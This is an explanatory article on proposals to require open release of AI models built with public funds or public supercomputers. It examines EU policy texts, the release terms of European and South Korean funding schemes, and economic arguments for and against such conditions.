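# Requiring open release of AI models built with public money or compute

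## What is being demanded, and where the idea comes from

Some advocates and officials want governments to require anyone who trains an AI model with public money, or on computers that the state owns or pays for, to release that model for everyone to use. This would be done through a release condition, meaning a term in a grant, prize or allocation of computing time that requires the recipient to publish the finished model or parts of it. The question matters in practice in the European Union, where the EU and its member states finance the EuroHPC supercomputers. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), 19 "AI Factories" are gradually coming into operation under the same programme. These centres often give universities and small companies free or subsidised computing time. Training a large model takes a great deal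 of computing, which would otherwise cost the developer a lot of money.

A government can support open models without requiring anyone to release one. It can fund projects to build and release them, or give preference to open release, for example by ranking applicants who promise it above those who don't. A requirement goes further because it denies public money and computers to companies that want to keep their models closed. Advocates and institutions often use the same slogans for all of these policies, but most of the European documents behind the demand are calls for funding or preference.

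### What there is to release

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that computes with them. A large language model often has billions of weights. To produce them, a developer runs training code over a body of data (for a language model, mostly text) and adjusts the weights until the model performs its task. Running the trained model doesn't require the data or the training code, so a developer can publish the weights without releasing either.

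Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. The weights alone are not enough to inspect the training data or to repeat the training to check it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer also releases the code and data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or at least a full account of the data, under a licence that allows any use.

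The terms "open" and "open-source" have no settled definitions for AI models. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Public AI* and define an "open model" as one whose architecture, weights and some documentation are released under open-source licences. For an "open-source model", they also require the code and the data. The European Commission uses "open-source" more loosely. It counts the French company Mistral AI, which it describes as a developer of open-weight models, among Europe's open-source successes. In an annex, it praises a different project, OpenEuroLLM, for releasing its training datasets as well as its weights.

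The licence matters as much as the files. The usual standard is the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria for software licences kept by the Open Source Initiative. Among other things, a licence must give access to the source code, let people make modified versions, and not discriminate against persons, groups or "fields of endeavour", meaning purposes of use. Licences that forbid commercial use, allow only research, or rule out uses the developer considers dangerous all fail the last criterion. If a condition required only that the model be released, a developer could therefore meet it by offering a download that a local start-up has no right to build on.

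### From public code to public models

The demand comes from "Public Money? Public Code!", a software campaign that the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) launched in 2017. It holds that when taxpayers pay for software, the public should get the code under a free licence, which lets anyone use, study, share and improve it. The argument for ordinary software is that the public has already paid for the writing and another copy costs next to nothing, so a second city with the same need should not have to pay again. A public body that has the code can also change suppliers without starting over.

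The demand for "public code" only partly carries over to models. Taken literally, it would release only a model's code, which is a small part of the model and the least valuable. If a developer publishes the training code but withholds the weights, other people get a program that does nothing useful until somebody pays to train the model again. Programmers can also read source code and correct it line by line, but nobody repairs a model by reading its weights. Changing what a model does generally means further training, which takes more data and computing.

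Running a model also costs money. Tristan Marcelin explains in the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) that using a model takes less computing than training it, and that a small language model can run on an ordinary computer while a large one needs powerful servers. A town hall can install a free word processor on the machines it already has, but to run a large model it has to buy or rent servers, even if the weights are free to download. This is one reason advocates of open models also tend to ask for public infrastructure.

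The FSFE's slogan fits best where an administration commissions a program for its own use and pays the whole bill. Models also differ in this respect, because the state more often supports someone else's project than commissions its own, and it may cover only part of the cost. The EU's Digital Europe Programme contributes €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026), out of a total of €38 million. That project set out to be open, so there is no need to argue over its release. A company that trains a commercial model mostly with its investors' money and partly on a EuroHPC machine is a harder case, because the slogan contains no rule for how large the public share must be before the public may claim the whole model.

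### What the public-AI proposals ask for

The demand also comes from the movement for "public AI", by which its advocates mean AI that serves public purposes, is open to all and stays under public control. Two white papers set out the movement's programme, but neither goes as far as a general duty to release models openly.

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and campaigners, says public AI has three essential features: public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods". Public access means AI is "universally available for free or at-cost", and public accountability means the public has ultimate control. The funding and upkeep of permanent public goods must last and must prevent "private enclosure", the conversion of a shared resource into somebody's property. In its roadmap, the network asks governments to invest public money in shared resources at each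 layer of AI development, in publicly run utilities and in new kinds of public good.

The ban on enclosure comes closest to a release condition, because a funded model that its maker later locked away would breach it. But the ban describes which systems count as public AI, and places no duty on a private developer that has received a grant. Access at cost does not require anyone to publish weights either. A public utility could meet that test by running a model on its own servers and charging users what the service costs, without releasing the weights. The network considers "open source AI" too limited a goal because the term does not specify whose interests the development process serves.

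Sieker and colleagues wrote their paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from Open Future, a think tank that works on digital commons. Their central demand is that public AI strategies ensure the continued availability of "at least one fully open-source model" whose abilities approach those of the best proprietary systems. To achieve this, they recommend investing in open models and the software around them, public compute (computing capacity that the state owns or pays for), and skilled people. They want a state-of-the-art "capstone model" with smaller specialised models beside it.

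The demand is for "at least one" to exist, so a single well-funded project could satisfy it even if every other user of public compute kept its models closed. The same paper also recommends "ensuring computing access for fully open projects", a preference that would give such projects a claim on public machines without shutting others out.

The authors' six-level scale of "publicness" gives little weight to openness by itself. The lowest level covers components that companies share freely, such as PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta released. OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reaches the fifth level and misses the sixth only because it relies on commercial computing. Their example of the sixth is Spain's Alia, which was built with public data, models and computers. A release condition could make a company's model more accessible, but on this scale the model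 would still lack a public function and public control.

### How far the EU institutions have gone

On 22 January 2026 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026) by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. Technological sovereignty is roughly the ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In recital M, members state that interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, "might benefit from policies such as" open-source first and "public money, public code". The recital does not address AI models. Recitals give reasons and create no duties, and the resolution as a whole does not bind the Commission or the member states.

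Other recitals do concern models, but they make different points. Members call very large computing centres essential for the "open and collaborative development" of the most complex models. They say that start-ups and small companies in particular should benefit from public computers, but don't mention there what those companies should publish in return. They also connect a "more democratic use of AI" with models that run on widely available hardware at moderate cost, though a model's licence does not determine what it costs to run.

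The Commission went further on 3 June 2026 with its Open Source Strategy, part of its policy communication on tech sovereignty (COM(2026) 503). In a passage on public administrations, the Commission says it is "guided by" the principle of public money, public code. The commitment covers the Commission's own digital systems: secure communication, office software, development tools and "data and AI capabilities". The Commission reserves the right to choose other solutions where security, confidentiality or the law requires it. It does not extend the principle to companies or universities that receive EU money.

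Elsewhere, the strategy treats models as something to fund. The Commission says it will promote open-source solutions, such as open-source AI models, in its calls for research proposals and its tenders, "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", which it does not specify there. The strategy defines open source as software under a licence that meets the Open Source Definition. That definition works for code, but it gives no test for whether a model counts as open when the developer has published the weights and withheld the data.

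The EU spends modest sums on open AI models. In its annexes, the European Commission reports €50 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to advance them. It also lists ELLIOT, a €25 million project to build models that handle text, images and sensor data, and DVPS, which has a €29 million grant for similar work. Both are meant to release their models and datasets openly. The Commission also mildly favours open release by grant holders more generally. It thinks that publishing software and other research outputs under an open-source licence should count towards their existing duty to spread their results.

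For monitoring, the Commission proposes to measure the share of relevant EU calls that include open source or open models in their scope, and the share of funded projects that "commit to, or deliver" such outputs. Neither indicator has a target or obliges projects to release models. EU bodies that do impose release conditions set them in the terms of individual schemes, such as the competitions for training models.

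Two other texts suggest that the omission is deliberate. For the planned AI Gigafactories, much larger computing centres where the EU is to buy computing time for developers, the Commission promises that users' "proprietary models" will remain under exclusive EU oversight. It evidently expects some models trained there to stay closed. EU institutions have also written an open-source obligation before, though the Commission has chosen indicators for models. The European Digital Identity Regulation requires the application software of the EU's digital identity wallet to be open source, with narrow exceptions.

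Critics of the strategy want different things from it. In the FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), Johannes Näder welcomes the strategy's recognition of the slogan but finds too few concrete goals, milestones and secure funds, and insists that the principle become "a mandatory requirement for public tendering". The FSFE also contrasts the €2 billion that the strategy is supposed to mobilise over seven years with the €264 billion that the EU spends every year, mostly on proprietary products. The tendering requirement would be an obligation, but it would apply to what public bodies buy. It would probably not cover a model that a company trains under a research grant, because the grant is not a purchase of the model.

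Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) objects to the scope of the Commission's strategy. Alek Tarkowski and Aditya Singh point out that the Commission first planned a strategy for "open digital ecosystems" and then narrowed it to open source, which left out shared resources other than code, such as scientific datasets and Wikimedia's projects. They think this is a serious mistake for AI, because code is only one of the inputs. They argue that without a European supply of data that developers may lawfully use, even capable open European models could depend on data outside European control. They propose public data collections and clearer copyright rules, which would make fully open models easier to build but would not require anyone to build one.

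### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The closest thing to binding law in the same package is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU regulation intended to expand computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. Under Article 42, a public body that holds the rights to software and makes it available for reuse under an open-source licence must do so through a catalogue linked to a central EU one. The body can still choose not to publish the software, and the rule does not cover software it licenses from a vendor. The proposed text is therefore weaker than the FSFE's description of it, which says that administrations must make software bought with public funds available for reuse.

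Article 41 would require the EU and its member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build their cloud and AI systems, taking into account security, total cost and other objective criteria. Neither article mentions models. A model under an open-source licence is arguably a "component", in which case Article 41 would encourage public bodies to use open models. It would still place no duty on a developer who trained a model with a grant or on a public supercomputer.

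Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, expect the Act as drafted to do more to preserve the status quo in public purchasing than to change it. They recommend turning the duty to encourage open source into an "open source first" rule. That would strengthen the preference for open source in what the state uses, but would not change what is required of recipients of public support.

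None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on the Act together, as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* procedure file. Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and a week later the European Parliament briefing still listed it as legislation in progress. Under the Commission's draft, the rules would apply from one year after the Act enters into force.

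## What release conditions say in practice

No general EU rule requires funded developers to release their models, so the existing obligations come from the terms of particular competitions, grants and computing programmes. Those terms vary widely, and some require much less than the word "open" in an announcement suggests.

### The parts of a condition

A release condition needs to specify what kind of public support triggers the duty to release, such as a grant, a prize or time on a public supercomputer. A funder can also set a minimum amount of support, so that a company that used a public machine for a short test doesn't have to release its whole model. Without a minimum, the duty is the same whether the state paid for a tenth of the training or all of it.

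A release condition has to specify whether the developer must publish only the weights, the weights and the training code, or everything needed to repeat the training. It should also specify which version of the model it covers. Training a language model first produces a base model, which only continues a text. Developers usually turn this into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and answers. If a condition mentions only "the model", a company could arguably publish the base model and sell the assistant.

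The licence determines what other people may do with the files. The deadline affects how useful the files are when they are released, because newer models quickly overtake older ones. A developer who may wait two years can release something that few people still want. Exceptions allow the developer to withhold some things, such as personal data or a model that could do harm.

The last part sets out what happens if the developer fails to comply. A funder that pays a grant in instalments can withhold the final one or demand money back. Computing time is harder to recover, because the developer has already used it by the time anyone can tell whether the model will be released.

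### The Large AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and runs the shared supercomputers, opened the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project, managed it. According to Futurium's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, a call notice on a Commission website, only small and medium-sized companies established in the EU could apply, and each had to apply alone. Applicants had to propose a language model with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and train it from scratch on LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy.

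Each winner was to receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours, to use in the 12 months after the award. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training. Two million GPU hours would run about 230 processors continuously for a year. The computing time was probably worth far more than the cash, since even at an assumed price of €1 an hour it would come to €2 million, eight times as much.

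The competition drew 94 proposals, and in June 2024 the Commission announced four winners. Lingua Custodia, from France, works on language processing for finance; Unbabel, from Portugal, and Tilde, from Latvia, work on translation; and Textgain, from Belgium, analyses hate speech. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours. Some accounts list five winners because EuroHPC later made extra time available on a third machine, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, AI-BOOST used it to give funding and 800,000 hours to the fifth-ranked proposal, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing.

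In return, the winners were either to publish their findings or to release their models under what the organisers of the LUMI computer call an "open-source license for non-commercial use". The organisers present this as an expectation, but CORDIS, the Commission's information service on research results, says the teams "will have to" do one or the other.

Even on the firmer reading, this choice lets a winner keep its model private. A company could train on the public machine, publish a paper about its methods and test results, and never share the weights. Other researchers might learn from the paper, but they could not run the model. To build a similar one, they would have to find their own computing time. The announced terms also don't specify how detailed the findings must be.

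A winner that chose to release its weights could still forbid commercial use. The phrase "open-source license for non-commercial use" is contradictory, because the Open Source Definition doesn't allow that restriction. A developer that did so would keep the commercial market for a model trained on public machines. That may have been deliberate, since the competition was meant to make small European companies more competitive.

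The organisers also had little power to act against a winner that published nothing. They chose winners based on proposals, so they awarded the prizes before there were any models to release, and the announcements mention no penalty for failing to publish.

At least one company did much more than its release condition required. Tilde published TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to LUMI, the licence is CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt the work, including commercially, if they credit its maker. Tilde's chief executive, Artūrs Vasiļevskis, described the model as a resource for governments, institutions and businesses that want to build national language models. A paper would have satisfied the condition, so the condition doesn't explain why Tilde released the model.

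Textgain planned to finish its model, CaLICO, in summer 2025, according to Techzine's *Belgian Textgain develops LLM to detect hate speech*. It is unclear whether Textgain and the other three winners released their weights or published only their findings.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The second competition, which AI-BOOST also managed, opened on 13 February 2026 and was for a single, much larger model. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a notice from the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, set a minimum of 400 billion parameters. A private company had to lead each bid, and the industrial participants had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants also needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters. The winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year.

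Accounts of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge differ on whether the winner must release its model openly. In the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the challenge is "expected to deliver open models" that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe will be able to use. This is a forecast and places no duty on the winner. Cineca lists compliance with open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture", among the benchmarks that the model "must meet". DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a summary by an association of small technology companies, lists a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models" as an eligibility criterion. If that is correct, a company that intended to keep its model closed could not enter. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the same competition without mentioning openness.

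On its strongest reading, the condition is a clear advance on the first challenge. A research paper can't replace the weights, and a ban on commercial use would defeat the purpose, since the Commission expects businesses to use the model. But "open weights and architecture" requires less than it seems to. The architecture is the plan of the model's layers and connections, and nobody can run the weights without it, so a developer who publishes usable weights has to disclose it anyway. The phrase omits training code and data. General open-science principles might cover them, but a winner could plausibly comply by releasing an open-weight model whose training nobody else can inspect or repeat.

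The detailed rules are in a Guide for Applicants, which entrants had to read before they applied. The public announcements don't name a licence, a deadline for release or a penalty.

On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes an "open-source" model that covers all 24 official EU languages and "will be openly available". In *400 Billion Parameter Model*, the German technology news site heise also expects a free open-source release. Domyn had already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, so it easily met the experience requirement.

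The plans have since become more definite. According to foreign press reports summarised in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), the model is to have about 500 billion parameters, and the consortium intends to publish it under an open-source licence in 2027. The consortium includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. On 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters that was also trained on Leonardo. This is not the model the prize is for, but its release may indicate that the company can use the machine well.

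### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM must publish as part of the work the EU is paying for. Its 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputing centres, and Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe*. The EU pays a little over half of the budget.

The grant very probably came from a competition that the Commission opened in February 2024, since the funding programme, timing and maximum grant of €25 million match. EU Grants' *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), the call document, sets out the fullest release condition of the European schemes. Recipients had to scale up an existing European model and release it under an open licence. They also had to make available "all relevant components", such as anonymised training datasets, algorithms and weights.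 The call contrasts this with existing open-source models, whose makers often keep the data to themselves.

The EU would reimburse half of the eligible costs, or three quarters for small and medium-sized companies, but the duty to release covered the whole model. In this case, funding about half of the eligible costs was enough for the public to claim the result, because applicants knew the terms in advance and were free not to apply.

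The Commission's call also contains a restriction that is hard to reconcile with its request for openness. For security reasons, a European entity free of foreign control was to license the model and its components "to European actors meeting the necessary conditions". A licence for Europeans only would fail the Open Source Definition's non-discrimination test. A separate clause requires recipients to use the results first in eligible countries, and another limits transfers and licensing.

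The restriction evidently didn't carry over into the release. The consortium has since published its first official model, the 9-billion-parameter Prelude 9B. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists the base model, intermediate versions, training data, code, training logs and test results, all under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use by anyone in any country. The consortium trained the model on Leonardo, using 1,024 GPUs and about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

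The consortium has yet to release the data for the last phase of training or a version of the model that follows instructions. It warns that the present model can't hold a conversation, has no safety filtering and is unsuitable as a chatbot without more work. A company or research group could do that work, but a town council that wants an assistant would have to wait.

Publishing the training data lets outsiders check what went into the model. Prelude's data cover 35 languages, for example, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the mix. Someone who wanted a better Latvian or Maltese model could see how little of each language the consortium had used and change the proportions. The data are also useful without the model. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reports that the project helped to build MixtureVitae, which it describes as the first permissively licensed dataset to match or beat strong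 datasets without permissive licences.

The call also gives the funder a way to enforce its conditions. Recipients normally get 80% of the grant in advance, but the Commission calculates the final amount at the end and can reduce it if they have breached their obligations. They must repay anything they received above that amount. Reducing the grant would not release the model, but a partner that withheld its part could lose funding.

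### Ordinary access to the AI Factories

Most companies that use the EU's supercomputers apply for time through the AI Factories rather than winning it in a competition. The general terms of access don't require them to release a model. According to EuroHPC JU, users commit to acknowledging the resources in related publications, contributing to events that publicise results, and submitting a report when their allocation ends. Individual calls can add conditions.

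Industrial users can choose among three levels of access. The lowest is for beginners, the second offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, and the third is for projects that need more. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, small and medium-sized companies pay nothing at any level if they use the time for innovation, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. A start-up could therefore train a model for free and keep it closed. When a large company pays the full price, there is little or no subsidy to justify a claim on its model.

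Scientific users have their own track, which is also free and covers mainly publicly funded research. They must provide the same acknowledgement, publicity and report. If their project has an EU grant, the grant also requires them to share the results, but they can do this through publications without releasing weights.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30% of the EU's share of access time for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI in science. The Frontier challenge uses at most 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity. These percentages are measured against somewhat different totals, but the EU offers far more computing time without a release condition than with one.

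Under the access policy, certain companies with awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, skip further evaluation and get priority on the industrial track. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment on the scientific track. EuroHPC could extend this treatment to open projects, as Sieker and colleagues' recommendation on computing access would suggest, and still let other applicants keep their models closed.

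### South Korea's foundation-model project

The South Korean government made openness part of a contest between companies. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT selected five consortia to build national foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research lead the consortia. The Korea Times, in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, puts the total support at 200 billion won, including data and GPUs. When it announced the selection, the ministry noted that the teams had proposed "high-level open-source policies" that would let other companies use the models commercially.

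These proposals allow more commercial use than the terms of the first European challenge, although the Korean state let the teams propose how open they would be. The advantage is that companies compete to be more open. A company with a valuable closed model can offer less openness and try to win on technical merit, which a fixed requirement would not allow. But a promise in a bid binds a company only if the funder writes it into the agreement, and "high-level" doesn't specify whether a team will publish its best model or a smaller one.

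The form of the support also complicates any demand for full openness. The government lends GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research, while SK Telecom and Naver Cloud provide GPUs for the project. The teams also get datasets worth about 10 billion won from bodies such as the National Archives and Statistics Korea, and broadcast video worth another 20 billion won. Broadcasters that license their video for training have not necessarily agreed to let anyone download it. A state that wants fully open models would have to buy the right to republish the data as well as to train on it.

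### The schemes side by side

The table sets out the announced terms of each scheme and, for OpenEuroLLM, those of the 2024 call that very probably funded it.

| Scheme | Public support | What the developer must publish | Licence | Timing | Consequence of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023–24) | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours for each of the four original winners | The model or research findings | May forbid commercial use | After 12 months | None announced |
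| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | Weights and architecture | None named in advance; EUROPA plans an open-source licence | EUROPA plans release in 2027 | None announced |
| OpenEuroLLM | Grant of 50% of eligible costs, or 75% for smaller companies | Weights, algorithms and anonymised training data | Open licence, but for European actors; Apache 2.0 in practice | Within a project of 24 to 36 months | Smaller grant, with repayment of any excess |
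| AI Factory access | Computing time, free for smaller companies and eligible researchers | A report on the work, but no model | Does not apply | After the allocation ends | None in the general terms |
| South Korea's national project (2025) | Share of 200 billion won in data, GPUs and other help | Models, as each team proposed | Commercial use allowed, as the teams proposed | None announced | None announced |

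## Who gains and who pays when a funded model is free

A developer that releases a model gives up the chance to charge for copies, and everyone else can use the model by paying only to run it. Supporters of release conditions think the public gains more than the developer loses. Opponents expect the developer to ask the state for more money to cover the loss, or to turn down the support.

### Paying twice

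The most familiar argument for release is that taxpayers should not pay twice, once through the grant and again through the price of the product. It is strongest when the state paid for the whole model. Suppose instead that a model costs €10 million to build, the state contributes €4 million and the company expects to earn the other €6 million from customers. A taxpayer who buys access then helps pay for both shares, but does not pay for the same share twice.

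The complaint is justified if the state gave more than the company needed, because the excess is profit. This is hard to judge when the state gives away computing time, because applicants don't bid for it and so never reveal how little they would have accepted.

### What a release condition costs

As an illustration, suppose a company can build a model at cost c. It takes part in a public scheme if the subsidy s plus its expected income from the model is at least c. That income is R if the model stays closed and r if the company must release it. Usually r is lower than R, but it is above zero because the company can still sell hosting, support or adapted versions.

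The smallest subsidy that gets the company to participate is c − R without a release condition and c − r with one, so the condition raises the necessary subsidy by R − r. The public gains if the added benefit to others is worth more than this increase.

Suppose a language model for a small country costs €10 million. The company building it expects to earn €6 million if the model is closed and €4 million if it is open, so requiring open release raises the necessary subsidy from €4 million to €6 million. If schools, public offices and other companies gain €5 million from the release, the public pays €2 million more and ends up €3 million better off.

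Requiring open release could cost the public more than it returns for a model that detects faults in one type of factory machine. This model also costs €10 million, but the company expects to earn €9 million from it if it is closed and only €2 million if competitors can use it. Open release therefore raises the necessary subsidy from €1 million to €8 million. If others gain €3 million from the release, the public is €4 million worse off after paying the extra €7 million, and the state should let the company keep its model closed.

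These results assume that the state adjusts the subsidy. If it offered a fixed €4 million for the language model and still required release, the company would have only €8 million to cover a cost of €10 million, so it would not build the model. If the state were already offering €6 million, requiring release would cost taxpayers nothing extra.

Governments rarely know R or r, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the difference. A funder could at least put a price on the release requirement by asking competing applicants how much subsidy they would need with and without it.

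A company that paid part of the cost may also object that it has to give away its own work along with the state's. The usual reply is that the company keeps its copy, loses only exclusivity and knew the terms when it applied. That reply is weaker if the condition covers things the company had before the project. In *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a study of Poland by the think tank Interface, one start-up attributed up to 95% of its value to data it had collected and labelled. A duty to publish weights would let such a company keep its data private, but a duty to release a fully open model might not.

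### Do release conditions deter companies?

No study appears to have directly tested whether release conditions deter applicants or increase reuse. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) calls the broader premise behind public computing programmes with openness mandates "contested and largely untested".

A study of 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models found that papers with only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely to rely on an open-weight model than papers with no identified funding. Accounting for model size reduced the difference to 2 points. This is a correlation among scientists who use models, so it doesn't show how a company would respond to a requirement to release one.

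The Polish study gives weak evidence that a release duty might deter applicants for public support. Interface interviewed five start-ups, four research and support organisations and the host of one AI Factory. Six of the ten raised concerns about the security of intellectual property, but they were mostly worried about protecting their data on shared machines. The interviewers did not ask them to choose between a subsidy with a release duty and no subsidy, and the Polish centres were not yet running.

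South Korea provides some evidence in the other direction. By the end of July 2026, all four teams then competing in the national project had published their weights, according to *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026). LG AI Research had replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0, which SK Telecom already used. Upstage permits commercial use but requires derived models to carry its "Solar" name. Motif Technologies requires written permission for commercial use. Large companies will evidently release models under permissive terms when state support is at stake. But the teams chose their own terms, so the contest isn't evidence of how many others would have stayed away if the terms had been fixed.

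Economic theory allows for either result. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market with a developer, a customer that adapts the developer's model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. The first developer may charge an initial low fee so that the customer gains experience with its model and doesn't switch to the rival. If a rule requires full openness, switching becomes so attractive that the first developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee immediately. The higher fee can discourage early use by more than the openness encourages it.

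The theory describes an "openness trap", in which this early loss exceeds the later gain from a rival model that is easier to adapt. Otherwise, the requirement does no harm or improves welfare. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. In this theory, the developer can still charge a licence fee after disclosing everything. A condition that demands a free commercial licence would abolish that fee, so the warning applies better to weaker conditions that leave commercial rights with the company.

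Developers can also respond by adjusting how much they release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a degree that developers choose strategically in response to rules. The EU competitions are worded loosely enough to allow this.

### Free copies and expensive machines

Another argument for release is that copying a trained model costs almost nothing. If a company charges for access, some people who would have benefited go without, even though giving them a copy would have deprived nobody.

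The weights may be free, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call weights alone "inert". Somebody still has to supply the machines, further training and software that turn them into a usable service. One Polish start-up considered running a model the most expensive part, because training lasts a month or two while a finished product runs day and night for years.

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models need public AI to support them. They want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as for the initial training, so that people without large budgets can build on competitive models. Publicly accountable institutions, such as universities and national laboratories, would host and maintain the models. Private companies would be "encouraged (or required)" to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

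A release condition would fit under the last of these principles, but it would be a small part of the programme. It would also be the cheapest part, because the state pays for training once but would have to fund a public service every year. Some of that money would help large companies. Tan and colleagues expect firms that promote open models to suffer without public action, so those firms would presumably gain from such action.

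If no public service runs the model, the companies that own the computers to run it may profit most. A few private companies hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). A large cloud company could offer a publicly funded model to its customers soon after release without having paid anything towards its training.

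In *The Openness Imperative*, a chapter in a report by the US research organisation AI Now Institute, Tiwari warns that openness can give a "fake veneer of positivity" to the consolidation of large technology companies. The cost of training and running open models favours organisations that already have resources. Tiwari nevertheless recommends making open licensing a condition of public funding, together with public governance and much stronger competition enforcement.

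That combination makes sense. Keeping the model closed would not solve the problem, because its developer would probably rent machines from the same cloud companies. If the weights are open, several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, and a public host can join them.

The form of public support matters too. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers whose authors received credits from cloud and AI companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on open-weight models, while those whose authors received hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to. This may be because a credit can be spent only on one supplier's platform. The result for credits is fragile, however, and was no longer statistically significant among papers with complete data on authors' countries.

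### What other people can build

Open weights let other developers adapt a model without paying to train their own. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers have also trained open models on public supercomputers. An international group trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on Jean Zay in France, and the non-profit LAION trained OpenCLIP, which connects images with text, on machines in Germany and Italy. Tan and colleagues credit such projects with prompting much further work, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

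The BLOOM and OpenCLIP teams wanted to release their models from the start. Their success is good evidence for funding open projects, but weaker evidence for forcing a company to release a model it would rather sell. Such a company could publish the weights with poor documentation and do nothing to help anyone use them.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also objects that if the training data are secret and only the developer has enough computing power, open weights give others a finished product but not the ability to make or challenge one.

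Mitchell Baker, who co-founded Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reaches a similar conclusion from experience with software. Baker wrote *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) for an institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Users who adopt somebody else's open model don't learn why its makers chose particular data or training methods, and they may be unable to maintain it if the makers stop. Baker therefore wants public money to fund people, project governance and usable products as well as models.

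Baker also proposes requiring every AI model project that seeks public funding to meet the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, which calls for detailed information about the training data but not the data themselves. This is one of the clearest general release conditions in the European debate. Projects that exceeded the definition's requirements would get more money and computing time. For public computers, Baker recommends reserving a fixed share for open projects, which would leave the rest available to closed ones.

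### Free use in both directions

A model that anyone can download is also free to foreign companies and to the developer's competitors. In the calculation above, a European funder might reasonably count the benefit to a hospital in Lisbon and ignore the benefit to a software company in California. More releases would then fail the test. But the funded developers also depend heavily on work that others have released, as South Korea's national project shows.

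The project was supposed to produce independent Korean models. In January 2026, critics identified Chinese components in several of them, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. They accused Upstage of using code from Zhipu AI to run its model, and SK Telecom of using code linked to DeepSeek. The licences allowed this use, and both companies replied that such code is separate from the model.

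Naver Cloud had gone further and used trained weights. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, included a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. The weights of Naver's and Alibaba's encoders had a cosine similarity of 99.5%, where 100% means they point in exactly the same direction. Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes adopting Qwen's design and continuing to train the encoder to handle Korean material better.

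Naver said it had comparable technology of its own but chose Qwen's encoder for compatibility and efficiency. The encoder reportedly made up about 12% of the model's parameters. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source technology but required them to reset any weights and train them again. It eliminated Naver on 15 January, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*.

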